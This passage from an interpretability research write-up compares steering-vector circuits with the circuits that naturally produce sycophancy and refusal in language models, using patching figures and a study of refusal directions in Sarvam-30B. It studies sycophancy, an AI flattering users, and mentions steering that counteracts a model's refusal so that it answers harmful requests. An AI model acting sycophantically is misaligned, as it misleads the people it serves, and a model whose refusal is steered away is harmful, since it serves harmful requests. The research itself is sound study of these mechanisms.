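All of these circuits consist of complete paths from the input. The top 3,000 connections scored well for both sycophancy coordinates, but many of them were close to the target and not part of a complete path. Choosing connections by rank alone would therefore have made the computation look compact.

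The researchers also measured how much of natural sycophancy the answer direction accounts for. While running the model with the sycophantic instruction, they replaced parts of its residual stream at one layer with values from a run with the opposite instruction. They recorded how far this shifted the model's preference between stored sycophantic and normal answers towards its preference in the opposite-instruction run.

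| Part of the stream replaced | Share of the preference shift removed |
|---|---|
| The coordinate along the direction | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| The complete stream | 80.8% |

The direction therefore explains less than a third of the natural change. Replacing the whole stream also leaves about 19%, probably because the replacement applied only to the answer, so later layers could still read the original instruction in the prompt.

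These figures also allow a rough comparison of F and N for the coordinate within this layer. If replacing the complete stream is the floor, N is 29.7/80.8, or 37%. F, the share that survives when everything except the coordinate changes, is (80.8 − 48.5)/80.8, or 40%. The closeness of the two values suggests that the direction and the rest of the stream contribute almost additively, with the rest contributing more.

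Refusal is probably more compact than sycophancy. The prompt sycophancy circuit in the table is more than 20 times the size of the refusal circuit, and the researchers disturbed only the relevant direction in both cases. But they also tested sycophancy against a natural change of instruction, and that change of test increased the search from about 15,000 connections to 200,000. They didn't do the same for refusal, whose circuit might also grow if its replacement values came from harmless requests.

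### Steering circuits and natural circuits

A circuit that carries a steering signal need not be the one that normally produces the behaviour. In the clearest case, sycophancy, steering passes through about 3,000 connections after the chosen layer, but reproducing most of the effect of an ordinary instruction took about 100,000 across all layers. The two circuits cover different ranges of layers, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The replacement test avoids this problem and shows that most of the natural effect at the chosen layer lies outside the steering direction.

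Part of the reason is that steering doesn't closely imitate an ordinary refusal. Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every token of the prompt and the answer. When they froze every head's attention pattern, which determines which tokens the head draws information from, steering lost only 8.8% of its effect. When they froze the information that the heads move, it lost 64%. The small loss from freezing attention patterns makes sense because the vector is already present at every token, so no head has to locate it. In an ordinary refusal, the evidence of harm may be in only a few words, and some heads have to attend to those words before the rest of the model can respond. A circuit found through steering could easily leave those heads out.

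Steering at a middle layer also can't show how the model recognised the harm in earlier layers. These circuits contain 8% to 11% of the model's later connections, not of all its connections.

Showing that a direction can cause refusal is also poor evidence that the model normally uses it. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B strongly along each of their 11 directions, it refused at least 98% of harmful requests and 88% to 100% of harmless ones, even though some of the directions were nearly at right angles to each other. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal. If so many directions can cause refusal, adding one of them can't show which the model relies on for a particular request.

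Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that the direction that controls refusal in Sarvam-30B is very different from the change that accompanies refusal. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages, so each token passes through only a few of its many specialised subnetworks. The controlling direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The difference between the model's internal state when it refused and when it complied was nearly at right angles to that direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

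Adding the harm direction throughout generation still made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length changed about 13%. Steering with the direction that separated refusals from compliant answers was unreliable, changing at most one answer in five.

Two different directions can still be part of one mechanism, because a component can read one direction and write another. The harm direction may belong to an early step in the process that ends in refusal. But the finding shows that researchers can't assume the direction they steer is the one later components write when the model refuses.

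When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction during a single pass through the model, the log-probability of a refusal token rose by 1.7 nats at the layer where they added it, but the effect had disappeared by the output. The model refused only when they kept adding the direction as it generated its answer. Scoring a circuit on one next-token prediction would miss whatever builds up over those steps, at least in a model that reasons before it answers.

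They also estimated what produces the refusal in the last layer. The expert subnetworks pushed towards refusal (+9.5) and attention pushed against it (−8.9). Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. Editing or ablating only the highest-scoring heads had no effect, although many answers in that test were unfinished when generation stopped. So the opposing effect may be spread across more heads than the ranking suggested.

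The evidence that steering works through the connections a model normally uses is stronger for refusal than for sycophancy. When researchers steer a model to answer a harmful request, the unsteered run is an ordinary refusal, and the steering counteracts a signal that the model produced itself. A circuit that carries the effect of steering must therefore include some connections through which that signal can affect the answer. But subtracting the same vector at every token can push the activation's coordinate along the refusal direction far below its value on a harmless request, and later components may respond differently to such low values.

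A more direct test would leave the model unsteered. Researchers could run it on harmful requests, replace only the values in the steering circuit with values from matched harmless requests, and compare the drop in refusal with the drop from replacing every connection after the same layer. The reverse run, in which only the circuit keeps its values from the harmful request, would give F. If both scores stayed high, the steering circuit would also explain well how the later layers normally produce refusal.
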